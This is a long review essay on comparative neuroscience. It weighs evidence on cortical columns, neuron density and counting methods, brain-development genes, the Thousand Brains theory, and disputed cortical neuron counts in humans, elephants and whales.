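Orientation columns vary across species. *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics* lists primates, cats, ferrets and tree shrews as having ordered maps, in which neurons' preferred angle changes smoothly across the cortex and circles around points called pinwheels. In rodents, neurons with different preferences are mixed together in a "salt-and-pepper" arrangement. The mixing isn't completely random, as *Spatial clustering of tuning in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ringach, Mineault and colleagues, 2016) found that neighbouring neurons in mice have slightly more similar preferences than distant ones.

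Marvin Weigand and colleagues suggested in 2017 that the number of neurons accounts for the difference. *Origins of Functional Organization in the Visual Cortex* describes their model, in which the number of cells in the primary visual cortex affects how they interact, and columns become more likely as the number rises. If the model is right, a species would not need a special adaptation to have an ordered map.

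In *Optimal wiring imposes fixed cortical hypercolumn sizes*, Weigand and Cuntz (2018) estimate that each pinwheel has about 30,000 neurons, whatever the species, and find that animals with room for fewer than about 300 pinwheels have no ordered map. Together, these figures imply that an ordered map needs roughly 9 million neurons. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the mouse's primary visual cortex has 250,000 neurons in one hemisphere, enough for only eight pinwheels. Their estimate for ferrets, which do have ordered maps, is 7.8 million, a little below the threshold. The ferret figure is rough because it assumes the same neuron density as their figures for all the other non-primates.

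The wallaby, a marsupial, has ordered maps, which supports the idea that such maps can arise in very different lineages. *Orientation pinwheels in primary visual cortex of a highly visual marsupial* reports hypercolumns about 1.4 millimetres apart in wallabies, compared with 1.1 in cats. Either the common ancestor of marsupials and placental mammals already had such maps, or they evolved more than once. Repeated evolution is more plausible if order tends to appear whenever a visual area has enough neurons.

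There are also counterexamples. Grey squirrels have sharp vision and a visual cortex about as large in area as that of some animals with ordered maps, but theirs has a salt-and-pepper arrangement. Tree shrews have orientation columns in a primary visual cortex of 60 square millimetres, while rabbits have no such columns in one of 80 square millimetres.

The comparison between tree shrews and rabbits may not refute the model, because the model depends on the number of neurons rather than on area. Tree shrews would need 150,000 neurons beneath each square millimetre to reach the threshold of 9 million, and rabbits would fall short of it if they had fewer than about 112,000 per square millimetre. Pigs could provide a further test. By Wallace and colleagues' figures, pigs have about 30 million neurons in this area, well above the threshold, but the team doubts that pigs have a clear map because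 their minicolumns are so irregular.

If Weigand and colleagues are broadly right, some columnar order results from having a large visual area, so it would be a mistake to count the columns and the extra neurons as separate advantages of a bigger brain.

### Are human minicolumns different?

Minicolumns are the only kind of column for which researchers have reported a consistent difference between humans and other apes. Daniel Buxhoeveden and colleagues reported in 2001 that minicolumns are wider in humans than in chimpanzees in part of the temporal lobe involved in understanding language. Buxhoeveden and Manuel Casanova also reported that minicolumns in a nearby region differ in size between the left and right sides of the brain in humans, but not in chimpanzees or rhesus monkeys. A 2008 study found that minicolumns in Broca's area, a frontal region involved in producing speech, are spaced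 more widely in humans than in any other great ape.

In *Spatial Organization of Neurons in the Frontal Pole Sets Humans Apart* (2011), Semendeferi, Teffer and colleagues tested whether this was limited to language areas by comparing eight humans with eleven apes (three chimpanzees, two bonobos, one gorilla, three orangutans and two gibbons). The team photographed layer 3 in four cortical areas. A computer program removed the smallest cells from each image and measured the average horizontal gap between the edges of the remaining cell bodies. The table gives the results in micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre).

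| Area | Humans | Great apes (lowest and highest species averages) |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal pole, the front tip of the prefrontal cortex | 59.5 | 36.4–41.8 |
| Primary motor cortex | 49.2 | 44.3–52.7 |
| Primary touch cortex | 45.3 | 37.5–41.5 |
| Primary visual cortex | 38.6 | 30.4–33.3 |

In the frontal pole, the gap was more than 40 percent wider in humans than in any other great ape. The human gap was also wider in visual cortex, but by a smaller amount, and in motor cortex it fell within the range of the other apes. The frontal pole isn't a classical language area, so the wider spacing is not limited to language areas.

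These gaps measure minicolumns only indirectly, because the program doesn't check whether the neurons form vertical strings. Semendeferi and colleagues therefore use "wider minicolumns" to mean that the cells are farther apart and fill less of the image. Wider gaps leave more room for dendrites, axons and synapses, so each neuron might receive more connections. But glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, could fill some of the space instead.

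Preserving brain tissue shrinks it, which can distort measurements this small. Semendeferi and colleagues reduced the problem by using brains that one laboratory had processed the same way. They also measured the share of each image that cell bodies occupy, which should change less if the whole tissue shrinks evenly. This share was 18 percent in the human frontal pole and 21 to 27 percent in great apes, so shrinkage alone is unlikely to explain the result.

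Brain size is harder to account for, because neurons tend to be less densely packed in larger brains. The team therefore treated each minicolumn as a hexagon, estimated its cross-sectional area, and divided that area by brain volume. The area grows with the square of the spacing between minicolumns. In the frontal pole, it was about 2.5 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees, while the human brains were about 3.4 times as heavy. By this measure, minicolumns in all four areas were narrower than expected for human brain size.

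That does not show that the human frontal pole is ordinary, because there is no obvious reason for a minicolumn's area to grow in proportion to brain volume. The data also fit a change specific to certain human areas better than a uniform effect of brain size. If a larger brain spread all neurons apart, human motor cortex should have wider gaps than chimpanzee motor cortex, but its gaps were slightly narrower.

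The evidence is limited. Individual humans ranged from 42 to 68 micrometres in the frontal pole, and the lowest value was about the same as the gorilla average. The 2008 study of Broca's area used the same brains, so its agreement with the frontal pole result is not independent confirmation.

The claim that humans have more minicolumns than apes in any given area has less support. Wallace and colleagues counted vertical bundles of axons in the primary visual cortex of two human, three chimpanzee and two gorilla brains, taking each bundle to represent one minicolumn. This area is larger in humans, at 2,300 square millimetres in one hemisphere compared with 1,570 in chimpanzees, but the human bundles were farther apart.

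Researchers estimated 0.8 to 2.6 million bundles in one human hemisphere and 2.0 to 2.7 million in a chimpanzee's. The human range is wide because counts from tissue sliced in two directions differed threefold. The data include only two human brains, one from an 81-year-old with protein deposits in the visual cortex, so they cannot show which species has more.

Wallace and colleagues did find that, across species from mice to humans, the number of bundles correlated almost perfectly with visual acuity, the fineness of detail an animal can see. But they calculated the number by multiplying bundle density by the size of the visual area, which is about 900 times as large in humans as in mice. Much of the correlation may therefore reflect the size of the area. Humans and chimpanzees also have nearly identical acuity, so the result doesn't explain what humans can do that chimpanzees can't.

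The distance between minicolumns has an even weaker connection to ability. Wallace and colleagues found no relation between bundle spacing and acuity, and pigs had the widest spacing, about 79 micrometres compared with 34 in humans. Semendeferi and colleagues suggest that wider spacing in the frontal lobe may support language and planning, but they measured neither.

Studies of autism come closest to a comparison among people. *The autistic brain in the context of normal neurodevelopment* describes a post-mortem study in which minicolumns were narrower and contained more neurons in autistic brains than in others. This difference between diagnostic groups doesn't show that wider spacing makes a person better at reasoning or language. Autism also involves many other brain differences that could affect how a person thinks.

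## Is the cortex one circuit that evolution copied more often?

In 1978 Mountcastle proposed that every part of the neocortex carries out the same basic operation. Visual and auditory cortex would then do different jobs only because they receive different inputs and send their results to different places. If Mountcastle was right, architecture and scale together explain human cognitive ability, because all mammals share an effective processing unit and humans have more copies of it.

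The failure to find a universal column doesn't rule out the proposal, which doesn't depend on columns with sharp borders. But cortex from different areas and species would have to be similar enough to do the same job.

Experiments on ferrets give some support to the idea that the cortex is one repeated circuit. Mriganka Sur and colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that axons from the eye grew into the part of the thalamus that normally relays sound. The auditory cortex then developed neurons that responded most strongly to lines at particular angles, and the ferrets responded to light that activated this cortex as something they saw rather than heard. But the map of these angles was less orderly than in normal visual cortex, so changing the input did not completely turn one kind of cortex into the other.

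Mountcastle later allowed for more variation. In *The columnar organization of the neocortex* (1997), he described local circuits that repeat within each area but can differ between areas in their cells, connections and how they process signals. In a chapter of *The Human Brain Evolving*, Buxhoeveden quotes him writing in 2003 of "different intrinsic operations in different cortical areas". This version is easier to defend but explains less, because if areas perform different operations, the human advantage could depend on which areas grew as well as on how much cortex there is.

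### Counting neurons under a patch of cortex

Much of the support for the idea of a repeated unit came from an Oxford study, *The Basic Uniformity in Structure of the Neocortex* (Rockel, Hiorns and Powell, 1980). The team counted the neurons in strips of cortex 30 micrometres wide and 25 micrometres thick, running from the surface of the brain down to the white matter, the mass of axons beneath the cortex. They sampled six areas of mouse, rat, cat, macaque and human brains.

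The averages fell between 102 and 115 neurons in every area of every species except in the primary visual cortex. There, the average was 268 in macaques and 259 in humans, with similar numbers in five other primates, including chimpanzees. Human cortex is thicker than mouse cortex, but its neurons are farther apart, and in these counts the two differences cancelled out.

A cutting error made the team more confident in its method. A macaque's visual cortex gave about 170 neurons instead of 270, and the team then found that someone had cut the slices 15 micrometres thick instead of 25. Slices that thin should give about 162 (270 × 15/25). But the count for human visual cortex was well below that of other primates until the team stained the slides again, more deeply, and saw small cells that they had missed. The method evidently depends on how well the stain shows small neurons.

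A count of 110 neurons in a strip with a surface of 750 square micrometres equals about 147,000 neurons per square millimetre. Rockel and colleagues also found that one human brain shrank by 18 percent in each direction during preparation. Correcting for this lowers the figure to about 99,000, close to the 100,000 that Wallace and colleagues assumed when they estimated the size of visual areas.

Herculano-Houzel, Collins and colleagues (2008) disputed the result in *The basic nonuniformity of the cerebral cortex*. They compared nine primate species and a tree shrew, and found that the number of neurons under a square millimetre of cortical surface varied threefold. The number rose with neuron density, and thicker cortex did not make up for wider spacing, as the Oxford counts had implied it would. They concluded that researchers cannot assume that columns in different primates contain the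 same number of neurons.

Five years later, Carlo and Stevens (2013), in *Structural uniformity of neocortex, revisited*, repeated the Oxford study with modern stereology, which estimates a total by counting neurons in small sampled volumes of sliced tissue. They reported that the 1980 result was accurate.

New evidence against it appeared the same year. In *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex*, Herculano-Houzel, Watson and Paxinos (2013) divided the cortex of four mice into 18 areas and used the isotropic fractionator, a method that dissolves tissue into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei and counts samples of it. The number of neurons per square millimetre varied 4.5-fold between areas. The table compares their results with the Oxford counts for roughly the same parts of the mouse cortex.

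| Area of mouse cortex | Neurons per strip (Rockel and colleagues) | Neurons per square millimetre (Herculano-Houzel and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 111 | 42,000 |
| Parietal | 105 | 60,000 |
| Motor | 109 | 67,000 |
| Touch | 112 | 84,000 (face); 111,000 (limbs and trunk) |
| Primary visual | 112 | 91,000 |

The two sets of numbers cannot both be right. In the newer mouse study, the team took the surface area of each region from a printed atlas instead of measuring it in the animals. An error in the atlas, or in cutting along a border, would distort the figure for that region.

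But studies that measured the surface directly also found large differences. Ribeiro, Ventura-Antunes and colleagues (2013), in *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many*, cut one hemisphere of a 65-year-old woman's brain into 101 slices. They found about 20,000 neurons per square millimetre at the front tip and more than 90,000 in the primary visual cortex. Slicing lost some tissue, so the true numbers are higher, but the loss was probably similar in every slice and would not explain the difference between front and back.

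Cahalane, Charvet and Finlay (2012), in *Systematic, balancing gradients in neuron density and number across the primate isocortex*, analysed cortex that other researchers had flattened and cut into small pieces. In baboons and galagos (small nocturnal primates), the number of neurons beneath each unit of surface area rose steadily from the front of the cortex to the back. Neuron density and number varied about fivefold, but thickness only about twofold. The gradient is easy to miss in slices because cortex at the back holds many more neurons but looks slightly thinner.

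Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers sampled the cortex. The Oxford team counted neurons in narrow strips at chosen sites, while the later studies dissolved whole blocks of cortex and divided the number of neurons by the surface area. Both sides agree that primate visual cortex is unusually dense in neurons. *Cortical cell and neuron density estimates in one chimpanzee hemisphere* (Collins, Turner and colleagues, 2016) reports that the primary visual cortex takes up 10 percent of a chimpanzee's cortical surface but holds 20 percent of its cortical neurons. That is 2.25 times as many neurons per unit of surface as in the rest of the cortex, close to the Oxford ratio of about 2.5.

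Columns with a clear anatomical outline also vary in their number of neurons. The columns for a rat's large whiskers range from roughly 10,000 to 30,000 neurons within the same small region, and those for whiskers lower on the face have more. If evolution copied a standard circuit, it did not keep the number of neurons fixed, even between neighbouring copies that do the same kind of work.

Comparisons with larger mammals also count against a constant number of neurons per square millimetre of cortex. *The elephant brain in numbers*, a 2014 paper from Herculano-Houzel's group, gives averages of 10,752 in the elephant, 80,064 in humans and 122,998 in the squirrel monkey. The *Corrigendum* to a study of pigs, antelopes and other hoofed mammals gives an average of about 19,900 for that group. Carlo and Stevens confirmed a constant number in only five species, so their result can't establish a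 rule for all mammals.

### What the counts mean for the common operation

Strict uniformity is therefore probably wrong, but this weakens Mountcastle's proposal less than it may seem, because two circuits can perform the same operation with different numbers of neurons. The counts refute the idea of a standard circuit with a fixed number of neurons.

The wiring is a bigger problem for the proposal. Wallace and colleagues describe studies of macaques and marmosets in which the lower dendrites of layer 3 pyramidal cells become wider, more branched and more densely covered in spines from the primary visual cortex forward through the later visual areas. A neuron with more inputs can combine more information, so these areas may not all do quite the same thing. But the main classes of neuron and many of their connections are very similar across areas. The cortex seems to have a common plan with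 local modifications, and nobody has yet shown how much the modifications change the computation.

The counts are still consistent with scale accounting for most of the difference between mice and humans. In the mouse study, one hemisphere had about 5 million neurons under 84 square millimetres of cortex, an average of 60,000 per square millimetre. The human hemisphere that Ribeiro and colleagues examined covered 94,050 square millimetres, about 1,120 times as much. It averaged 49,000 neurons per square millimetre before any correction for lost tissue, and the elephant paper gives a human average of 80,000. With either figure, the number of neurons under each square millimetre differs between the two species by about a third at most, far less than the area does.

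Elephants show why surface area alone is a poor measure of how many units a brain has. The elephant paper reports a cortical surface of 257,067 square millimetres. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a study of 486 people in which the two hemispheres together covered 135,000 to 190,000 square millimetres. If every square millimetre held the same number of equally capable units, elephants should have greater cognitive ability than people. The copying explanation works better if neurons matter more than area, because elephant cortex has so few neurons per square millimetre.

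### How development could copy a unit

In 1988, Pasko Rakic, a neuroscientist at Yale, proposed the radial unit hypothesis, which describes how an embryo could make a larger cortex out of the same kind of unit. Stem cells called founder cells line a fluid-filled cavity deep inside the embryo's brain. In the first phase, each founder cell divides into two founder cells. In the second phase, a founder cell's divisions also produce neurons, which climb along a long fibre toward the surface of the brain. Later neurons pass the earlier ones, so each founder cell builds a vertical stack, which Rakic called a radial unit.

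Extra divisions have different effects in the two phases. Suppose an embryo starts with 1,000 founder cells, which double ten times and then produce 100 neurons each. That gives 1,024,000 founder cells and about 102 million neurons. One more doubling gives 2,048,000 founder cells and about 205 million neurons. This doubles the area of the cortical sheet but doesn't make it thicker, because each stack still has 100 neurons.

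If the extra division comes in the second phase instead, each founder cell makes one more neuron, so every stack has 101 neurons and the total rises by only 1 percent. Evolution can therefore enlarge the cortex greatly by slightly delaying the switch from the first phase to the second.

The thousandfold difference in cortical surface area between mice and humans corresponds to about ten doublings. Humans and chimpanzees differ much less in neuron number, by about 1.4 doublings according to Vanderhaeghen and Polleux's figures, or one according to Lancaster's lower estimate. The later switch in human organoids fits the hypothesis.

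Even a single doubling requires many more neurons at this scale. Lancaster calculates that making 8 billion additional neurons, over the roughly 112 days in which a human embryo and fetus produce cortical neurons, requires almost 3 million more per hour. She thinks that more stem cells and a longer period of neuron production both contributed.

The hypothesis has needed some amendments. Most cortical interneurons form in a different part of the embryonic brain and migrate sideways into the cortex, so a radial unit does not produce all the neurons in its column. Vanderhaeghen and Polleux estimate that interneurons make up 25 to 30 percent of neurons in human cortex and about 20 percent in rodents. In mice, related neurons also drift sideways a little. Intermediate cells can multiply before they become neurons, so the second phase can add more neurons than the simple arithmetic gives.

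Stacks also don't all receive the same number of neurons. Cahalane and colleagues explain the front-to-back gradient by the timing of the second phase. In macaques it starts at about the same time everywhere but finishes up to three weeks earlier in some frontal regions than at the back. Founder cells at the back therefore have time to divide more and build stacks with more neurons. Cahalane and colleagues suggest that neurons at the front start growing their branches earlier, which would help explain why they are larger and farther apart.

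The radial unit hypothesis can therefore accommodate uneven neuron counts. *Evolution of the human brain*, a 2014 review, concludes that the primate cortex grew mainly by adding radial columns, even though columns vary in size and number of neurons. Timing explains some of the differences between regions.

### Genes that multiply the founder cells

Researchers can study human-specific genes to test whether such changes happened in our own lineage. New genes often arise when an old gene is accidentally copied, after which the copy can change. Two human-specific genes that arose this way, *ARHGAP11B* and *NOTCH2NL*, affect stem cells in the developing cortex. Other human-specific genes act on synapses.

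*ARHGAP11B* is a partial copy of an older gene and arose after the human and chimpanzee lineages separated. In 2015 Wieland Huttner's laboratory put it into the brains of mouse embryos. The embryos made more intermediate cells, and some developed folds in the cortex, which is normally smooth in mice.

Huttner's laboratory and Japanese colleagues then produced marmoset fetuses that carried the gene. In 2020 they reported that the fetuses had a larger cortex than normal, more neurons in the upper layers and some folding. They did not let the animals come to term, partly because they could not foresee how the gene would affect them, so they could not study behaviour. Mice that carried the gene into adulthood kept a larger cortex and had more flexible memory.

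Organoids provide a closer comparison with apes. Adding *ARHGAP11B* to chimpanzee organoids roughly doubled the number of intermediate cells they made, and blocking the gene's effect in human organoids reduced the number to about the chimpanzee level. This is good evidence that the gene contributes to the differences between human and chimpanzee cortical development.

*ARHGAP11B* acts mostly on intermediate cells, so it should add neurons to the stacks, especially in the upper layers, more than it adds stacks. This is not quite the effect that the radial unit hypothesis requires. But Jorstad and colleagues found that, in the one area they examined, upper-layer neurons made up a similar share of excitatory neurons in humans and other great apes. Either other changes offset the gene's effect there, or its effect in a complete human brain is smaller than in the experiments.

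*NOTCH2NL* fits the hypothesis better. It is a family of partial copies of *NOTCH2*, a gene in a signalling system that keeps stem cells from turning into neurons too soon. Chimpanzees and gorillas have only versions that don't work. In 2018, groups led by Vanderhaeghen in Belgium and David Haussler in California reported that in human organoids without the genes, stem cells turned into neurons early and the organoids stayed smaller. They also reported that adding one of the genes to human cortical cells first enlarged the pool of stem cells and later produced more neurons, as an extended first phase should.

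Evidence from patients supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. People missing a stretch of chromosome 1 that includes *NOTCH2NL* genes often have small heads, and people with an extra copy often have large ones. Both groups have a higher risk of developmental disorders. The stretch contains other genes too, so we can't tell from these cases alone which gene affects head size.

Vanderhaeghen and Polleux caution that a mouse cell may lack features that a human gene needs to work normally, and that organoids rarely form properly ordered layers. These experiments show that single genes can change how many neurons a developing cortex makes, but not how much each gene contributed to the overall difference between humans and chimpanzees. Apart from the memory result in mice, they provide little evidence about thinking.

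### The Thousand Brains theory

More copies would matter for cognition only if the copied unit does something useful. The most detailed recent proposal about what it does is the Thousand Brains theory, in which Jeff Hawkins and colleagues suggest that each cortical column learns models of whole objects.

To do this, a column would need information about what the sensor is detecting, such as a curved edge under a fingertip, and where the sensor is in relation to the object. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that cortical columns track this location with cells similar to grid cells, neurons outside the neocortex that help animals track their position in a room. The column would store each feature together with its location and update the location whenever the finger moves.

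Suppose a fingertip touches something smooth and curved, and a column's stored models of a cup, a bowl and a can all fit. If the finger then moves and finds a handle where a cup would have one, that rules out the bowl and the can. A person who grasps the object with several fingers doesn't need to move as much, because the columns can compare their results. If one column's candidates are a cup, a bowl and a can, and another's are a cup and a jug, only the cup is on both lists. Hawkins calls this voting. The theory takes its name from the thousands of models of the same object that different columns would hold.

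The theory departs from the usual account of perception, in which signals pass through a series of areas and only the later ones represent whole objects. Neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to edges in a tiny part of the visual field, which seems too little information to recognise a cup. Hawkins and colleagues reply that the eyes move constantly, so a column can gather information over time. They also extend the theory to abstract thought, which they regard as movement through a structured space of concepts. This extension would connect the number of columns to human reasoning, but it is the part of the theory with the least evidence.

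Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, tested the first software that implements the theory, which they named Monty after Mountcastle. Monty consists of learning modules that act as columns. Each module receives input from a small moving sensor and builds its own models of objects. Monty had to recognise household objects from a standard collection and determine their orientation.

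Monty learned structured models that let it recognise objects reliably in new conditions. It classified them mainly by their overall shape and could detect symmetry, such as that of a plain bowl, which looks the same after it turns. It decided where to move its sensor next both by simple reactions to what the sensor detected and by using its models of the objects. Both methods sped up recognition, and voting between modules sped it up further.

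Monty learned by directly linking features that occurred together, much as synapses between neurons that fire together grow stronger. This let it keep learning new objects quickly and with little computation. Leadholm and colleagues say this compares favourably with current deep learning systems, though they describe Monty as in a "nascent stage" of development.

The test shows that many semi-independent modules can recognise objects by moving, remembering locations and voting. This answers one possible objection to the theory, that small modules with a narrow view could never learn whole objects. It doesn't show that cortical columns work this way, because the brain may solve the problem differently, and Monty's modules don't simulate a column's neurons or layers. Recordings from real cortex would be a better test, since the theory predicts that neurons in many columns, even in primary sensory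 areas, track where a sensor is on an object.

The Monty software also offers little evidence about why humans differ from other animals. Monkeys can easily recognise a cup and its orientation. Adding modules that vote made Monty's recognition faster, but humans also have abilities such as algebra, which no amount of faster object recognition would provide. Such a system would support the idea that humans reason better because they have more columns only if it gained new abilities when its designers added more modules of the same type.

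## How many cortical neurons do humans and other mammals have?

If humans think better than other mammals because they have more cortical neurons, or more copies of a cortical circuit, no other mammal should have as many cortical neurons as humans. Most counts fit this prediction. African elephants, for example, have a cortex more than twice as heavy as the human cortex but with only about a third as many neurons. Whales are a disputed exception. One laboratory has reported 37 billion cortical neurons in pilot whales, though another group expects about 3 billion.

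All neuron counts for large brains are estimates. Researchers count the neurons in a small sample and multiply, so the result depends on how well the sample represents the whole. Nearly all modern figures come from two methods, which sample the brain in very different ways.

### Counting nuclei in a liquid

Neurons are packed unevenly in the brain, so a sample from one place can mislead. The isotropic fractionator, which Herculano-Houzel and the neuroscientist Roberto Lent published in 2005, avoids this by making the tissue uniform before anyone takes a sample. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, used it in four steps:

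1. They cut the tissue into blocks and weighed each one.
2. They ground each block in detergent, which breaks the cells open but leaves their nuclei floating in a known volume of liquid.
3. They added a fluorescent dye that sticks to DNA, shook the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly, and counted the nuclei in four tiny samples. Each cell has one nucleus, so the average per millilitre times the total volume gives the number of cells.
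4. They treated another sample with an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons but not of other brain cells. They checked at least 500 nuclei to find the share that carried it, and multiplied the number of cells by that share.

Suppose a sample of 100 nanolitres contains 100 nuclei. That is 1 million nuclei per millilitre, so 200 millilitres of liquid would contain nuclei from 200 million cells. If 10 percent of the nuclei carry NeuN, the block had 20 million neurons.

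Uneven packing doesn't matter with this method, and neither does shrinkage, because a shrunken block has the same number of nuclei. But if a cut is in the wrong place, some neurons get counted in the wrong part of the brain. The method also destroys the tissue, so nobody can check afterward which cells were in which layer.

The antibody is another possible source of error, because neurons without NeuN are counted as non-neuronal cells. In *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues (2017) accept that a few types of neuron lack the protein but judge them too rare to affect the totals for major brain structures. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, the Oxford mathematician Alain Goriely (2024) adds that NeuN levels change as neurons mature.

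### Counting neurons in slices

Stereology leaves the cells in place in slices of tissue. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, applied it to ten long-finned pilot whales from a hunt in the Faroe Islands, using one hemisphere from each:

1. They cut the hemisphere into slabs 1 centimetre thick and laid a grid of points over each slab. The number of points that landed on cortex, times the area each point represents, times the thickness of the slab, gives the volume of the cortex.
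2. They took small bars of cortex at regular intervals from a random starting place, and cut a slice 40 micrometres thick from each bar.
3. They stained the slices and counted the neurons inside imaginary boxes, each with an area of 4,500 square micrometres and a depth of 20 micrometres.
4. They divided the number of neurons by the total volume of the boxes to get a density, and multiplied the density by the volume of the cortex.

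The average density was 30.9 million neurons per cubic centimetre and the average volume was 1,209 cubic centimetres, which gives about 37 billion neurons.

Mortensen and colleagues counted an average of only 198 neurons per animal, so each counted neuron represented nearly 190 million in the final total. With so few, the estimate depends heavily on the counting boxes falling in representative places. The observer also has to tell neurons from glia by their appearance. Any shrinkage of the tissue raises the density, though they put the shrinkage at less than 5 percent.

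The two methods usually agree. *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums* (Ridgway, Brownson and colleagues, 2019) cites direct comparisons, including one in humans and macaques, that found no consistent difference between them when researchers sampled enough cells.

### The counts so far

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues compiled most of the figures in the table. The pig and giraffe figures come from *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*, a 2014 study of hoofed mammals by Kazu, Maldonado and colleagues. All the measured figures come from the isotropic fractionator.

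| Animal | Cortical neurons (billions) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 16.3 | Measured in four men |
| Gorilla | 9–10 | Inferred |
| Orangutan | 8–9 | Inferred |
| Chimpanzee | 6–7 | Measured, perhaps only in part |
| African elephant | 5.6 | Measured in half the brain of one adult, then doubled |
| Minke whale | 3.2 | Measured in half the brain of one adult, then doubled |
| Baboon | 2.9 | Measured |
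| Rhesus monkey | 1.7 | Measured |
| Giraffe | 1.7 | Measured in half the brain of one juvenile, then doubled |
| Domestic pig | 0.3 | Measured in half the brain of one animal, then doubled |

The gorilla and orangutan figures are estimates from formulas that relate the size of primate brains to their number of neurons, and these estimates could be too high. The formula that gives gorillas 10.3 billion also predicts 24.5 billion for humans and 8.2 billion for chimpanzees, both higher than the measured figures.

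The chimpanzee figure is less certain than its label implies. The study that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues cite for it compared counting methods in the primary visual cortex, so the total for the whole cortex may be partly extrapolated. The giraffe weighed 470 kilograms, while adults typically weigh more than 1,000.

The elephant brain has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as the human brain, but 97.5 percent of them are in the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel's group speculates that the elephant needs so many there to control its trunk. If the number of neurons in the whole brain explained cognitive ability, elephants should surpass humans, so the argument from neuron number depends on counting cortical neurons separately.

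An older estimate, based on neuron density and cortical volume, gave the elephant 7 to 8 billion cortical neurons. That is 25 to 43 percent more than the newer count, but only about half the human number.

### How certain is the human figure?

The best-known number in this field is 86 billion neurons in the whole human brain. It is the average of four brains from men aged 50 to 71, which Herculano-Houzel, Lent and others counted in 2009. Goriely asked how closely an average of four brains can pin down the average for all men. The usual answer is a 95 percent confidence interval:

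mean ± t × s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation, which measures how much the brains differ; n is the number of brains; and t is a multiplier that grows as n shrinks. With n = 4 and s = 8.1 billion, s/√n is about 4 billion and t is 3.18, so the margin is 13 billion either way. From these four brains, we can conclude only that the average is between 73 and 99 billion.

Lent's group later counted neurons in five brains from women aged 71 to 84 and found an average of 67 billion. Goriely's interval for these women is 61 to 73 billion, which barely touches the interval for men.

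Nobody knows why the two results differ. The women's brains were lighter, averaging 1,291 grams against the men's 1,509. If the number of neurons were proportional to brain mass, scaling the women's average to the men's brain mass would give 79 billion and close most of the gap. But among the five women, the second-lightest brain had the most neurons and the second-heaviest had the fewest. The women were also older, although people seem to lose few cortical neurons in normal ageing. Goriely thinks differences in how the two teams cut and handled the tissue could also have contributed.

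In *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, Lent (2025) defended the original figure. He stressed how hard it is to study postmortem human brains and recommended using such estimates with caution. The difficulty justifies the small sample but doesn't narrow the interval.

Goriely's intervals are for the whole brain, and the cortex has only about 19 percent of the brain's neurons (16.3 of 86 billion). If that share holds across Goriely's full range of 61 to 99 billion, the average human cortex has 12 to 19 billion neurons. Ridgway and colleagues give a similar range of 15 to 20 billion from several studies. The upper end comes from stereology, so the two methods give reasonably close counts for humans.

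### The whale dispute

The methods give very different estimates for whales. In 2007, Nina Eriksen and Bente Pakkenberg used stereology to estimate that a minke whale has 12.8 billion cortical neurons. In 2014, Mortensen and colleagues at the same laboratory estimated 29.1 to 46.3 billion in ten pilot whales. They concluded that the number of neurons in the human cortex can't explain why humans are cognitively superior, at least to whales and dolphins.

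Mortensen and colleagues had reason to trust their sample. They estimated the sampling error at 8 percent and the observed variation between animals at 14 percent, so the ratio of the squared error to the squared variation was about a third. Stereologists usually want this ratio to be no more than half.

Ridgway and colleagues, a separate group in California, also estimated that some members of the dolphin family, which includes killer whales and pilot whales, have more cortical neurons than humans. They measured neuron density at four places in the cortex of a killer whale whose brain weighed 6,215 grams, and reported an average of 16,270 neurons per cubic millimetre. Grey matter, the cortical sheet itself, made up 44 percent of the brain's mass, which gives an estimate of about 43 billion neurons.

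Their average is too high because it gives each layer equal weight, even though layer 1 of whale cortex is thick and has almost no neurons. If layer 1 took up a third of the cortex and the other layers shared the rest equally, the average density would be about 13,100 and the total about 35 billion, which is still more than twice the human number.

The groups that use the isotropic fractionator expected whales to have far fewer cortical neurons. Kazu and colleagues found in 2014 that hoofed mammals, the closest living relatives of whales, have few cortical neurons for the size of their brains, and predicted that whales would have fewer than humans. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues tested the prediction on an adult male minke whale from the Icelandic hunt. They divided the cortex of the right hemisphere into 148 blocks, processed every block, and doubled the result.

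| Whale | Estimate from slices (billions) | Isotropic fractionator (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Minke whale | 12.8 | 3.2, measured |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 37.2 | About 3, predicted |
| Killer whale | About 43 | 4.7, predicted |

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues blame undersampling for the earlier minke whale figure. The 2007 team examined 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices and counted at most 215 neurons per brain. If they used about 20 counting boxes per slice, the average box contained less than one neuron. Neuron density also varied almost fourfold across the blocks, so a few small samples could easily misrepresent the whole.

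This is a fair criticism of the older estimate's precision, but it doesn't explain why the estimate was four times as high. The densest of the 148 blocks had 4,510 neurons per milligram. If every box had landed in cortex that dense, the total would have been about 5.1 billion, far below 12.8 billion. Small samples should also err in both directions, but the estimates for all ten pilot whales were 29 billion or more, so chance can't have raised them all from about 3 billion.

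Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues add that small boxes would miss neurons but still catch the much more numerous glia, and that the two methods give similar counts of glia. They compare the 98 billion glia from 2007 with their own 133 billion non-neuronal cells, about a third of which would belong to blood vessels. But 85 billion of the 133 billion cells are in the white matter. If the 2007 team counted only grey matter, as the same laboratory did in pilot whales, the comparable number is about 32 billion glia. The older study would then have found about three times as many glia as the new one, as well as more neurons, which suggests that a difference in method or tissue affected both counts.

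The new count could also be too low if the antibody failed to mark many neurons. The team's argument that its count of non-neuronal cells fits the pattern in other mammals doesn't rule this out, because 9.6 billion unmarked neurons would have raised that count by only about 8 percent. But the antibody clearly worked in the cerebellum of the same brain, where it marked about 71 percent of the cells.

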